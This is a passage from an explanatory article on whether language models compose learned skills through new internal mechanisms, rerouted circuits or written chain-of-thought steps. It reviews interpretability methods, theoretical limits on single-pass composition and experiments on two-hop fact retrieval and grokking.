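# Does composing known skills require new internal mechanisms or only the rerouting of existing circuits?

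## Skills, circuits and the rival answers

A language model composes skills when it applies one learned operation to the output of another. Let f be the operation that reverses a string of letters, and g the operation that doubles the first letter. Given "abc", f produces "cba", and g applied to that produces "ccba". The order matters, since doubling before reversing would produce "cbaa". Each operation is a primitive skill, meaning one that the model already performs reliably on its own. The intermediate result, "cba", is called the bridge value, and g must receive it for g(f(x)) to be correct.

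Models that can compute f(x) and g(x) separately often fail to compute f(g(x)). In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues report that a model trained only on separate string functions became excellent at each but could not combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem-solving, models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed when a problem needed both.

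*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports starker results for a model whose weights never change. Each skill is a block of 20 learned input vectors placed before the problem. One skill shifts a row of digits to the left, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. With both blocks in one call, mean accuracy across the pairs of skills was at most 7.6 per cent in each of seven set-ups. When the first answer was returned as text and fed into a second call, accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 per cent. Two calls also allow more computation, as the paper points out, so the written intermediate value may not account for the whole improvement.

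Further training can close the gap. The question is what has changed inside the network when it does.

### Learned or latent

The question bears on a dispute about what post-training, the later stages of training, does. A base model is the network after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In RL, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as a correct final result.

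*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers disagree over whether post-training mainly elicits capabilities the base model already had or induces new ones. Composition is a good test case because the component skills are known. Yuan and colleagues hold that RL can teach a model to chain skills it already has, and they count the result as a new skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite outcome in a different task. RL on chained problems brought no improvement when the earlier SFT data contained no chained examples, even though the model had the sub-skills.

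Test scores alone will not settle whether composing known skills requires new mechanisms. The usual behavioural test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem given enough attempts, the skill was presumably latent. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, ran this test on a small network that rewrites strings of symbols. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest classes. After reinforcement learning (RL), the same network reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. This is strong evidence of a change in what the model can be expected to do. But 1,024 attempts cannot distinguish a solution that the base model would produce once in a million attempts from one that it could never produce. Identifying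 which parts of the network produce a solution also requires examining the network's internals.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models at issue are transformers, which hold a vector for each input token and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The stream does no processing itself, but all communication between layers goes through it.

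Attention heads move information from one position to another. For a head with input vectors x, the output at position i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where A, the attention pattern, comes from softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x). The query and key matrices W_Q and W_K fix where the head looks, that is, how much position i draws from each position j. The value and output matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies from there. A head that helps with reversal might, when the model is about to produce the first letter of its answer, place its attention on the last letter of the input and copy that letter's identity forward. The two halves are separable. Training could redirect the head's attention to some other position and leave the copying untouched.

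Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers apply a non-linear transformation to the information at each position separately. They do much of the model's computation other than moving information between positions.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to add numbers modulo 59. An operand could be a number or a letter assigned a number earlier in the prompt, as in "b=17, b+19". They found that the last MLP layer does the addition in both cases. When the operand is a letter, attention finds its number and passes it to that layer. Isolated from the rest of the network and tested on every pair of numbers, the layer gave the right answer 99.94 per cent of the time.

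### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

To identify which parts of a network produce a behaviour, researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are its components, usually attention heads and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one has written to the residual stream. Every component writes to this stream and all later ones read from it, so there are many edges. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small, a modest model by present standards. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that suffices for a given behaviour.

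An edge has no weights of its own. Elhage and colleagues show that its strength depends on the product of the earlier component's output weights and the later component's input weights. Training can therefore change a connection only by changing a component at one end of it, so the distinction between "different wiring" and "different parts" is less sharp than a graph suggests.

The standard tool for finding circuits is activation patching, which takes three runs of the network. In the string example, the clean run uses the prompt with "abc" and the corrupted run uses "abd", for which the right answer is "ddba". The third run uses "abc" again but replaces one component's output with its output from the "abd" run. If the answer moves from "ccba" towards "ddba", that component carries information about the last letter. Patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is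 necessary, and patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) extended the method across models by giving a component in the base model the activation of its counterpart in a fine-tuned one.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is switched off, commonly by fixing the excluded components at their average output. In its simplest form it is F(C)/F(M), the circuit's score over the full model's. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads in the model Llama-7B that, without the other heads, tracked which object was in which box with an accuracy of 0.66. The full model also scored 0.66, so the circuit's faithfulness was 1.00. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a stricter version that first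 subtracts the score left over when every node is off:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 90, the circuit 82 and the fully disabled network 10, the result is 72/80, or 0.9.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the model, and the model may be wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, extracted circuits with faithfulness above 77 per cent from a model that still did badly at the arithmetic being tested. A faithful circuit for g(f(x)) in a base model therefore does not prove that the model can compute g(f(x)). Faithfulness also depends on which edges the experimenter leaves active. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any node in the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this can raise a circuit's apparent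 accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected edges. Studies of whether training has changed the edges therefore need a test that distinguishes individual edges.

### What could have changed

Training may have built a new mechanism, a computation that no component or set of components performed before. In the string example, the network might learn to copy the last letter twice and then read the remaining letters backwards. This rule turns "abc" into "ccba" without passing through "cba". Abdulsalam and colleagues observed something similar in their network's output. Their grammar allowed "ae" to shrink to "c" and "bc" to shrink to "a". After RL, the network would go from "bae" to "a" in one step. This step is new in the output, but the output alone does not show whether a new computation produced it.

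Training may instead have rerouted existing components. Rerouting changes which components pass information to which others, or when, but not what each one computes. The reversing components still reverse and the doubling components still double, but the doubling components now take their input from the result of the reversal instead of from the prompt. Within one forward pass (a single run of the network from bottom layer to top), a layer can use only the output of earlier layers, so if the doubling components sit below the reversing ones, no rewiring can get "cba" to them before they run.

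Finally, perhaps nothing about the skills has to change. In chain of thought, the model writes the intermediate result "cba" as text, reads it back as part of its input, and applies g as it would to any other string before it answers. The two-call results in *When Skills Fail to Compose* are the clearest case, since the weights stayed frozen. Ordinary post-training will change some weights even if this answer is right, but those changes need only make the model more likely to write down the intermediate result.

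The accounts can be true of the same network. Exoo and colleagues' transformer first learned an adder, then reused it by learning attention that supplies it with the values of letters. Whether to call that new attention structure rerouting or a new mechanism depends on how large a unit counts as a mechanism.

The terms used in published papers don't reliably distinguish new mechanisms from rerouted ones. Wang and colleagues describe a "new circuit" after fine-tuning, but in their experiments the nodes stayed much the same and the edges changed two to three times as much, which fits rerouting better. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the post-trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. Such a head already existed in the base model, and it may have done the same job for other tasks. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*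 (2026), "routing" refers to which intermediate outputs a problem reuses, which is a property of the task and not of any attention head. A "new skill" in Yuan and colleagues' sense, a behaviour that the base model never showed, could come entirely from rerouted parts.

"Sparse parameter updates" refers to the finding that post-training, RL in particular, may leave a large share of the weights unchanged at some stated numerical tolerance. This finding describes the weights and is compatible with both a new mechanism and rerouting, so it does not compete with either answer. A small set of altered weights in one MLP layer could add a new computation, while an equally small set in the query and key matrices of a few heads could redirect their attention. Conversely, an update that changes every weight by a tiny amount might leave all the computations as they were.

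### What each answer predicts

The table lists the results one would expect under the plainest version of each account, for the kinds of experiment researchers have run. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents some property of the text, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one stage of training.

| Evidence | New mechanism | Rerouting | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
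| Weights | Changes in the weights that determine what some component computes; their number is open | Changes mainly in the weights that determine where components look and what they read; their number is open | None needed for the skills; perhaps a change that makes the model write the step |
| Circuits | Nodes or groups of nodes with a function found in neither skill's circuit | The nodes of the f and g circuits, with different edges between them | The f circuit at work while the model writes "cba", the g circuit afterwards, both as before |
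| Features | Some with no counterpart in the base model | The same features, active in other places or on other inputs | The same features, active one after the other |
| Swaps between checkpoints | Attention patterns from the trained model are not enough; the base model also needs the new component's weights or outputs | Attention patterns from the trained model give the base model much of the composed skill | The written "cba" from the trained model gives the base model most of the composed skill |
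| Frozen weights | No choice of input or added activation yields the chain in one pass | A suitable input or added activation can yield it | The chain works over two passes with the bridge value in the text |

Few of these predictions are decisive alone. The circuits row rests on the assumption that a difference between two extracted circuits is a difference in the network, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions from one model on one task returned different subgraphs that did the same computation. A network can also store more features or circuits than it has dimensions (superposition). These have to share neurons and weights, so a familiar node may have an unfamiliar function.

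Swapping attention patterns or weights between versions of a model comes closer to a causal test, as a study outside composition illustrates. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied why models give up correct answers when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They ran a checkpoint from before the final RL stage with the later checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers, and did the same in reverse. The swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's sensitivity to the hint. In a separate test, between a base model and its post-trained version, copying the query and output weights of the heads most involved barely changed the behaviour. Copied heads still take their input from the receiving model's other layers, so a null result from copying weights rules out only those weights as the cause.

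If some input makes a network with frozen weights chain f and g in one pass, the network already had the mechanisms it needed. Failure to find such an input is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, frozen models chained learned digit skills in one call with operations those skills had been paired with in training, at a median accuracy of 100 per cent. A general inability to compose in one pass therefore does not explain the models' failures on other pairings.

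## Chain of thought: composition through written steps

Two calls can succeed where one fails partly because a single pass can perform only a limited number of dependent operations. Each layer works on what earlier layers have produced, and the number of layers is fixed. Writing an intermediate result into the text gets around this limit, because the next pass starts again from the bottom layer with that result as one of its inputs. Theorists have proved versions of both the limit and the way around it. In their proofs, the difficulty is moving information to where the network needs it.

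### The limit on a single layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a prompt that contains two lists. One list gives each person's mother and the other gives people's professions. The prompt then asks for the profession of John's mother. If she is Helen, "Helen" is the bridge value. Each list has n entries. The transformer consists of one layer with H attention heads, and each head outputs d numbers stored to a precision of p bits. The theorem is that if

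H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

then the layer cannot answer every such question correctly.

The proof recasts the problem as a conversation. Grace holds the list of mothers, Faye holds the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Suppose the question is what John's mother does, and Grace tells Xavier that she is Helen. He still needs Helen's profession, but Faye doesn't know the question is about Helen, so her message has to cover everyone. With n people and n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, so specifying one takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits than that, at least two different lists produce the same message. Those lists give at least one person different professions, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier cannot tell which is right.

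An attention layer has the same bottleneck. A head's output is a weighted average over all the tokens in the prompt, so Faye's tokens contribute only d numbers to its numerator and one to its denominator. At p bits per number, that is (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p for the layer's H heads.

GPT-2 small has H = 12 heads in each layer, and each outputs d = 64 numbers. At p = 16 bits of precision, one layer could pass on H(d + 1)p = 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. For lists of n entries, n log₂ n exceeds this once n reaches 1,218. Beyond that point the theorem also gives a minimum error rate over random lists and questions, R/(3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p. This minimum is about 14 per cent for 2,000 entries and 30 per cent for 10,000, and it can never exceed a third.

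The result is narrower than the phrase "cannot compose functions" suggests. The proof shows that one layer cannot find an entry in a long list when the position that has to answer does not yet hold the name to look up. As Peng and colleagues remark, the lookup of the mother plays almost no part in the proof, because Xavier is simply given its result. The theorem also concerns arbitrary functions that the prompt spells out entry by entry. Reversing a string and doubling its first letter are fixed rules that a model has in its weights, so no party has to transmit them and the bound does not apply.

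### Several layers

A second layer can look up Helen's profession after the first has found her name, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument breaks down there. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for several layers that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Their task chains L functions, each of which takes the previous result together with a further input from the end of the prompt. A transformer with L layers that reads from left to right fails at this task whenever

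Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a very small transformer succeeds.

With the dimensions of GPT-2 small, Hdp is 12,288. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the bound takes effect only for prompts of at least 12,288²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than a thousand digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes the bound as asymptotic. The bound proves that depth matters in principle, but it does not explain why models with dozens of layers fail to chain two simple string operations. Those failures more likely come from what the layers learned in training.

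Still, both bounds come from a shortage of routing, so more powerful MLP layers would not help. In the conversation between Grace, Faye and Xavier, each person has unlimited computing power and only the messages are restricted. The multi-layer proof also depends on the order of the prompt. The function that the network needs last comes first in the text, and tokens in a left-to-right model cannot attend to anything after them. Chen and colleagues show that an encoder, in which every token can attend to every other, needs only about log L layers for the same task.

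### What written steps add

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses Boolean circuits to measure how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. Boolean circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and are different from the circuits that researchers extract from transformers. The central theorem is that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a Boolean circuit with T gates can, for any T that grows polynomially with the input length. Without the intermediate tokens, and with numbers stored at constant precision, a constant-depth transformer cannot even tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

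The proof constructs such a transformer, which writes one token for each gate. Suppose gate 3 computes NOT of input 1, and gate 4 computes AND of input 2 and gate 3. After the network writes the value of gate 3, attention retrieves that value and input 2, the MLP layer computes AND, and the network writes the result as token 4. The network had to compute the value of gate 3, but it can now read that value like any other input. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting its depth to zero.

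The network also needs each gate's type and the addresses of its inputs, for example that gate 4 is an AND gate that reads positions 2 and 3. The construction stores this information in the position encodings, the vectors that a transformer adds to each token to mark its place in the sequence, and uses a separate set of encodings for each input length. The text therefore contains only the values, and all of the circuit's wiring is in the weights.

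Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to compose a series of permutations of five elements. The networks learned the task when they wrote out the steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, which is chance. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the networks more labels to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other networks with the same partial results as labels but did not let them read those results back. These networks did not learn the task well, so having the results as input helped beyond the extra supervision.

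How much written steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of length n. The result for no steps comes from earlier work, and several of the limits rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
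|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that highly parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Nothing beyond what a program with about log n bits of memory can compute, so it still cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

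These differences matter for long chains, but g(f(x)) needs only one written bridge value. Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/Hdp) written steps to apply a listed function repeatedly. For GPT-2's dimensions and a list of a million entries, the square root is 9, and the proof multiplies it by 1/100, so the bound is less than one step.

All these theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. A trained model can do worse with written steps than without them. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Qwen-7B scored 28.7 percentage points lower on the programming benchmark HumanEval when it wrote out its reasoning.

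### The argument that no new mechanism is needed

Suppose a model can double the first letter of any string in its context, and has just reversed "abc" and written "cba" in its answer. The written tokens go through the same layers as tokens a user typed. If the doubling skill works on strings wherever they appear, the components that turn a typed "cba" into "ccba" will do the same with the written one. It doesn't matter which skill's components are in earlier layers, because the doubling components run in a later pass than the reversing ones. A network that composes in a single pass might have to store the same skill or fact twice, once in its lower layers and again higher up, but writing the step out makes the second copy unnecessary. On this view, neither skill needs further training.

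The argument is persuasive as far as the two skills go, but something still has to run them in the right order. Given the prompt "reverse abc, then double the first letter", a model has to split the request in two and write "cba" instead of guessing at a final answer. It then has to choose doubling as the next operation, because reversing again would return it to "abc". It has to apply doubling to the string it has just written; if it attends to the string in the prompt instead, it will answer "aabc". Finally, it has to stop at "ccba", because another doubling would produce "cccba".

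In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the experimenters chose the skill for each call and stopped after the second, so the high accuracy over two calls does not show how a network would manage the sequence on its own.

At least one of these tasks is routing in the strict sense. Reading "cba" instead of "abc" depends on which string the attention heads attend to, so training could shift them to the latest written string and leave the doubling components alone. Choosing the next skill is harder to classify because it requires some record of which instructions the model has already carried out. Perhaps the base model already keeps such a record, since it was trained on many worked solutions and lists of instructions, and post-training only makes the model use it. If nothing in the base model kept this record, the component that keeps it after post-training is a new mechanism, even though reversing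 and doubling are unchanged. Reinforcement learning on composed problems could, in principle, train the model to choose the next skill without changing the skills themselves.

Finding the right written value can also take computation. Merrill and Sabharwal had to design a mechanism, the layer-norm hash, to let a transformer look up earlier results exactly. It converts each number into a unit vector, and two of these vectors have a dot product of 1 only when the numbers are equal. An attention head can then use a number as a query to find the position that holds it. Real models also need a way to retrieve written values, but they may use a different one.

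A model that writes the steps out therefore doesn't need an internal connection between the two skills, but it does need to control a sequence of passes. That control is more general, because applying the next instruction to the latest result would work for any pair of skills, while a connection from reversing to doubling works only for that pair.

### Editing the written value

If the text carries the bridge value, changing that value in the text should change what follows. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested this on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on two tasks. One was multiplying long numbers digit by digit. The other was finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. They replaced one number in the model's working with a random one, deleted everything after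 it, and let the model continue.

In one example, the researchers changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was computing 8493 × 7, and the model wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451. A program would give the same result if someone changed the variable during its run, and the researchers counted an edit as successful when the output matched a simulation of this kind. Edits succeeded markedly less often in multiplication than on the grids, most commonly because the model used a shortcut. When the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967 × 1000, the next digit changed accordingly, but the partial product did not. The model had apparently learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1, without using the digits it had just written, so a written value can be correct even when the model doesn't use it.

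The words around the values contributed little. Zhu and colleagues trained some models on working that contained only numbers and symbols, and these performed about as well as models trained on the full text. Replacing the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector also left accuracy on multiplication nearly unchanged, though it lowered accuracy on four-by-five grids by 9 percentage points. But when the researchers merged neighbouring grid results, so that the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions between one stored value and the next, accuracy on the larger numbers fell almost to zero. This fits the theoretical account, in which each pass can do a limited amount of work and the stored value lets the next pass continue from there.

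These experiments are the most direct evidence that a model can compose skills through the text it writes, but they show less about what training changed. Zhu and colleagues updated all the model's weights on the same kinds of problem they later tested, and they did not compare the arithmetic components before and after. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to fetch written values, to compute single-digit products in a new way, or both.

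### The heads that fetch the value

Li and colleagues' construction requires attention to do a similar lookup at every written step to fetch the values for the next operation. Researchers call a head that does this in a trained network an iteration head. It is a clear example of a routing mechanism in the weights, because it brings together the latest result and the next piece of input, while other components perform the operation. A network can reuse the same head at every step, so a longer chain doesn't necessarily require more heads.

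Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, found heads with a related role in a small transformer. They trained it on documents generated by short random programs, which applied functions to a set of 30 objects and could loop over objects or introduce a new object as the result of a function. In a three-layer model with two heads per layer, one head in the top layer attended to earlier tokens that came from the same line of the program as the token the model was about to predict. When the prompt gave examples of a two-step calculation, this head picked out the matching step in earlier examples.

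The researchers then restricted the top-layer heads to attending to matching positions. This improved predictions on the training documents and raised accuracy on written two-step problems when the prompt contained few examples, whereas it should have hurt the model if attending to those positions were a side effect. The same restriction in other layers made predictions worse. Hahn and Goyal propose that the lower layers identify the structure of the text and the top layer then gathers information from corresponding positions. This procedure would work equally well for a single function and for one step of a chain, because both require applying a function to the last token. If they are right, written composition in this model uses the mechanism that already handles primitive skills. However, the evidence for the full procedure is indirect and comes from one small network.

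### Combining functions that never met in training

Hahn and Goyal also tested whether a model must be trained on two functions together before it can compose them. They chose two functions and never put both in the same training program. After training, they gave the model up to 14 solved examples of the composition in its prompt and asked for the next answer, without changing its weights. Even their largest model, with 85 million parameters, failed when it had to give the answer alone. Their smallest model, with two layers and 14 million parameters, succeeded when the examples showed the intermediate result before the answer and it had to write both. Written steps also worked for chains of three and four functions, where none of the models could answer directly.

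This is close to a pure case of the written-steps account. The models had never learned anything specific to this pair of functions, yet they could chain them once they wrote out the bridge value. The control must have been general enough to apply to a new pair.

The ability to continue a pattern step by step depended, however, on training data with the right structure. When Hahn and Goyal removed loops from the programs that generated the training documents, or removed the steps that introduced new objects, the models could no longer learn tasks from examples in the prompt. The examples in the prompt also helped by showing the model how to split the task, which function came first and where to end. A model that receives only an instruction has to work these out itself.

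The same study also tested prompts that placed the intermediate result after the answer, as an explanation, which separates the effect of order from that of content. These prompts helped the larger models somewhat, but less than writing the result first, and did little for small ones. An explanation can make the task clearer, but the model still has to produce the answer before it can read the intermediate result. Hahn and Goyal found the same ranking of prompts with text-davinci-003, an early commercial model from OpenAI, which they asked to reverse, shift and swap letters in strings of ten characters.

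### Tokens with no content

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that extra tokens can help even when they contain no intermediate values. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three short digit sequences in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For lists of 12 sequences, a network that produced a row of dots before answering reached 100 per cent accuracy, while one that answered immediately reached 66 per cent, close to chance on this task.

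A dot cannot store a result in the text, but each dot has its own vector in the residual stream at every layer. Pfau and colleagues describe how a network could use these vectors. At each dot, one layer would add a different pair of entries, and the next would check whether a third entry cancels the sum. The final position would then collect the results. To confirm that the dots held useful information, they froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98 per cent when the layer had access to 60 per cent of them.

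Higher accuracy with written steps therefore does not by itself show that a model uses the values in those steps. It may instead be using the additional positions for computation that the text does not reveal. Editing the values, as Zhu and colleagues did, can distinguish the two explanations, because changing a token that only provides an extra position should not change the answer predictably.

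The training needed to make dots useful suggests that this is not the usual explanation. The successful networks were trained on an equal mixture of dot sequences and worked solutions that listed the sum of every pair, and these sums can be calculated independently. Networks trained on dots alone stayed at about 71 per cent on lists of 14 entries, no better than answering immediately. When the worked solutions were instead serial, with each step depending on earlier results, the networks failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Most human reasoning in training text is serial. Earlier tests that Pfau and colleagues cite found no gain from filler in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, though results for such early models are weak evidence about current ones.

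Dots also cannot replace written values in long chains. A transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens still solves only problems in TC⁰, because the dots add positions but no sequential layers. They suit a task like 3SUM, which consists of many small sums that the network can compute in parallel. In g(f(x)), the second skill needs the first one's output. With only dots between question and answer, the bridge value has to pass from reversing to doubling through the network's internal vectors, within its fixed stack of layers. This is still latent composition, but with more positions available for computation.

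## Composition within a single forward pass

When a model outputs no intermediate steps, the bridge value exists only as a vector in the residual stream, starting at some layer. Most research on this case uses two-hop questions, in which f and g each look up a fact. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires one lookup from the song to John Lennon, the bridge value, and another from Lennon to Yoko Ono. The facts are usually stored in the model's weights, so whether the second lookup can follow the first depends on which layers hold them.

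### The order of the layers

Suppose that layer 10 of a 32-layer network stores the fact that Lennon performed *Imagine*, and layer 20 stores the fact that Ono was his wife. By layer 10, attention has brought "performer" and "Imagine" together at one position, and the MLP there adds a vector for Lennon to the residual stream. Layers 11 to 19 leave this vector in place. The MLP at layer 20 takes it as input and adds a vector for Ono, which the remaining layers turn into an output.

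If the two facts swap layers, the network finds Lennon at layer 20, but the fact about his wife is in layer 10, which has already run. When layer 10 ran, the stream contained nothing about Lennon, so the network could not look up his wife. It therefore cannot combine the two facts, even though it knows both. It can still answer "Who is John Lennon's spouse?" because that question puts his name in the stream from the start.

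Rerouting cannot send a value back to an earlier layer, so the network needs a second copy of the fact about his wife above layer 20 or a copy of the fact about the song below layer 10.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, worked out how much failure this constraint could explain. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance, so a model with no other limitation should answer about half of its two-hop questions correctly. Storing facts in more than one layer would raise that figure. Accuracy far below half must have another cause.

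### A second copy of the facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed a network acquiring such copies. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. Each fact had the form (Barack, wife, Michelle), but with arbitrary symbols in place of the words. The training data also included two-hop facts such as (Barack, wife, born in, 1964). Five per cent of the single facts were not used in any of these two-hop facts.

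After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted over 99 per cent of its training data but had never answered more than 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions correctly. With roughly 50 times as much training, its accuracy became almost perfect on new combinations of facts that had been used in two-hop training. Improvement that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. On combinations of facts held out of two-hop training, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

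The researchers examined the network with activation patching and with the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden vector by the network's output matrix to find the token it most resembles. In the grokked network, the layers up to 5 perform the first lookup, which finds Michelle and places her at the position of "wife". "Born in" stays unchanged at its own position until the layers above 5 combine it with Michelle to produce 1964. The network therefore stores Michelle's year of birth twice, in the lower layers for the direct question about her and in the upper layers for questions in which she is the bridge value.

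Before grokking, the network mostly answered from memory, linking "Barack, wife, born in" to 1964 as a single item. Wang and colleagues explain the change by comparing how much each circuit has to store. In their main run, the training data held 273,600 two-hop facts. The memorising circuit stores all of them plus the 40,000 single facts, or 313,600 items. The generalising circuit stores at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the circuit that stores less, and stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier. A higher ratio of two-hop to single facts had the same effect. At 18 to 1, the network answered 96.7 per cent of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. More data at the same ratio made no difference.

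The two hops developed differently. At the start of the grokking phase, the vector for Michelle was already in layer 5, but replacing it hardly affected the answer. Its influence grew during grokking. The first hop therefore involved rerouting, because the network began to use the result of a lookup it already performed. The second lookup was a new mechanism, since the upper layers had not previously retrieved a year of birth from an internal vector. It works like the lookup in the lower layers but uses different weights, and the network had to learn it separately.

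This also explains the failure on held-out facts. If "Michelle was born in 1964" appears in training only as a single fact, a copy in the lower layers is enough to get it right, and nothing in training favors storing another in the upper layers. For questions that relied on such facts, layer 5 still contained the correct bridge value and second relation, but the upper layers had no fact to retrieve with them.

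Wang and colleagues tested the explanation on a task that needs two facts but in no particular order. To decide which of two people is younger, a network can look up both ages at once in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. If missing copies caused the earlier failure, the network should handle held-out facts on this task, and it did. They also returned to two-hop questions with a network whose top four layers used the same weights as its bottom four, so any fact stored in layer 2 was also stored in layer 6. Accuracy on held-out facts rose, though much more slowly than on familiar ones.

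### Which hop fails

Wang and colleagues used held-out facts for both hops, so they could not tell which hop was responsible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, built the same kind of artificial world and tested all four combinations. They also trained a looped network, in which the top four layers again share the weights of the bottom four.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Accuracy of looped network |
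|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Succeeds | 100% |
| Held out | Familiar | Improves, but later | 97% |
| Familiar | Held out | Stays near chance | 97% |
| Held out | Held out | Stays near chance | 84% |

Only the second fact has to be familiar from earlier chains. To find out why the first does not, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. In the example, this would mean replacing the Michelle vector produced by "Barack, wife" with the one produced by "Malia, mother". Early in training, these swaps made the model answer incorrectly. Later the vectors became interchangeable, first those from familiar facts and then those from held-out facts, and accuracy on the first two rows of the table rose in the same order. Once all the facts that lead to Michelle produce nearly the same vector, an upper-layer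 lookup that works with one of them also works with the others.

The network's difficulty with the second fact stems from how it learns single facts. Given the prompt "Michelle, born in", it has retrieved 1964 by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert that result into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly, whereas two-hop questions required more complicated processing. Training on single facts therefore does not train the upper layers to look up facts.

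To test this, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, using hidden vectors for the entity and relation as input instead of words. Accuracy on the two failing combinations rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions. The bridge value had already been reaching the upper layers, but those layers lacked the lookup needed to use it. This suggests that in a standard network, composing with an unfamiliar second fact requires new computation in the weights.

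The looped network is closer to pure reuse, because its second lookup runs on the same weights as its first. Training still has to produce a bridge value in a form that those weights can use. The cosine similarity between a bridge entity's layer-5 vector and the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an input was about zero in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. The benefit was smaller in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues trained looped networks on natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, accuracy with two held-out facts was 66 per cent for a GPT-style network and 62 per cent for one based on the newer Llama design.

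### Whether a grokked circuit accepts new facts

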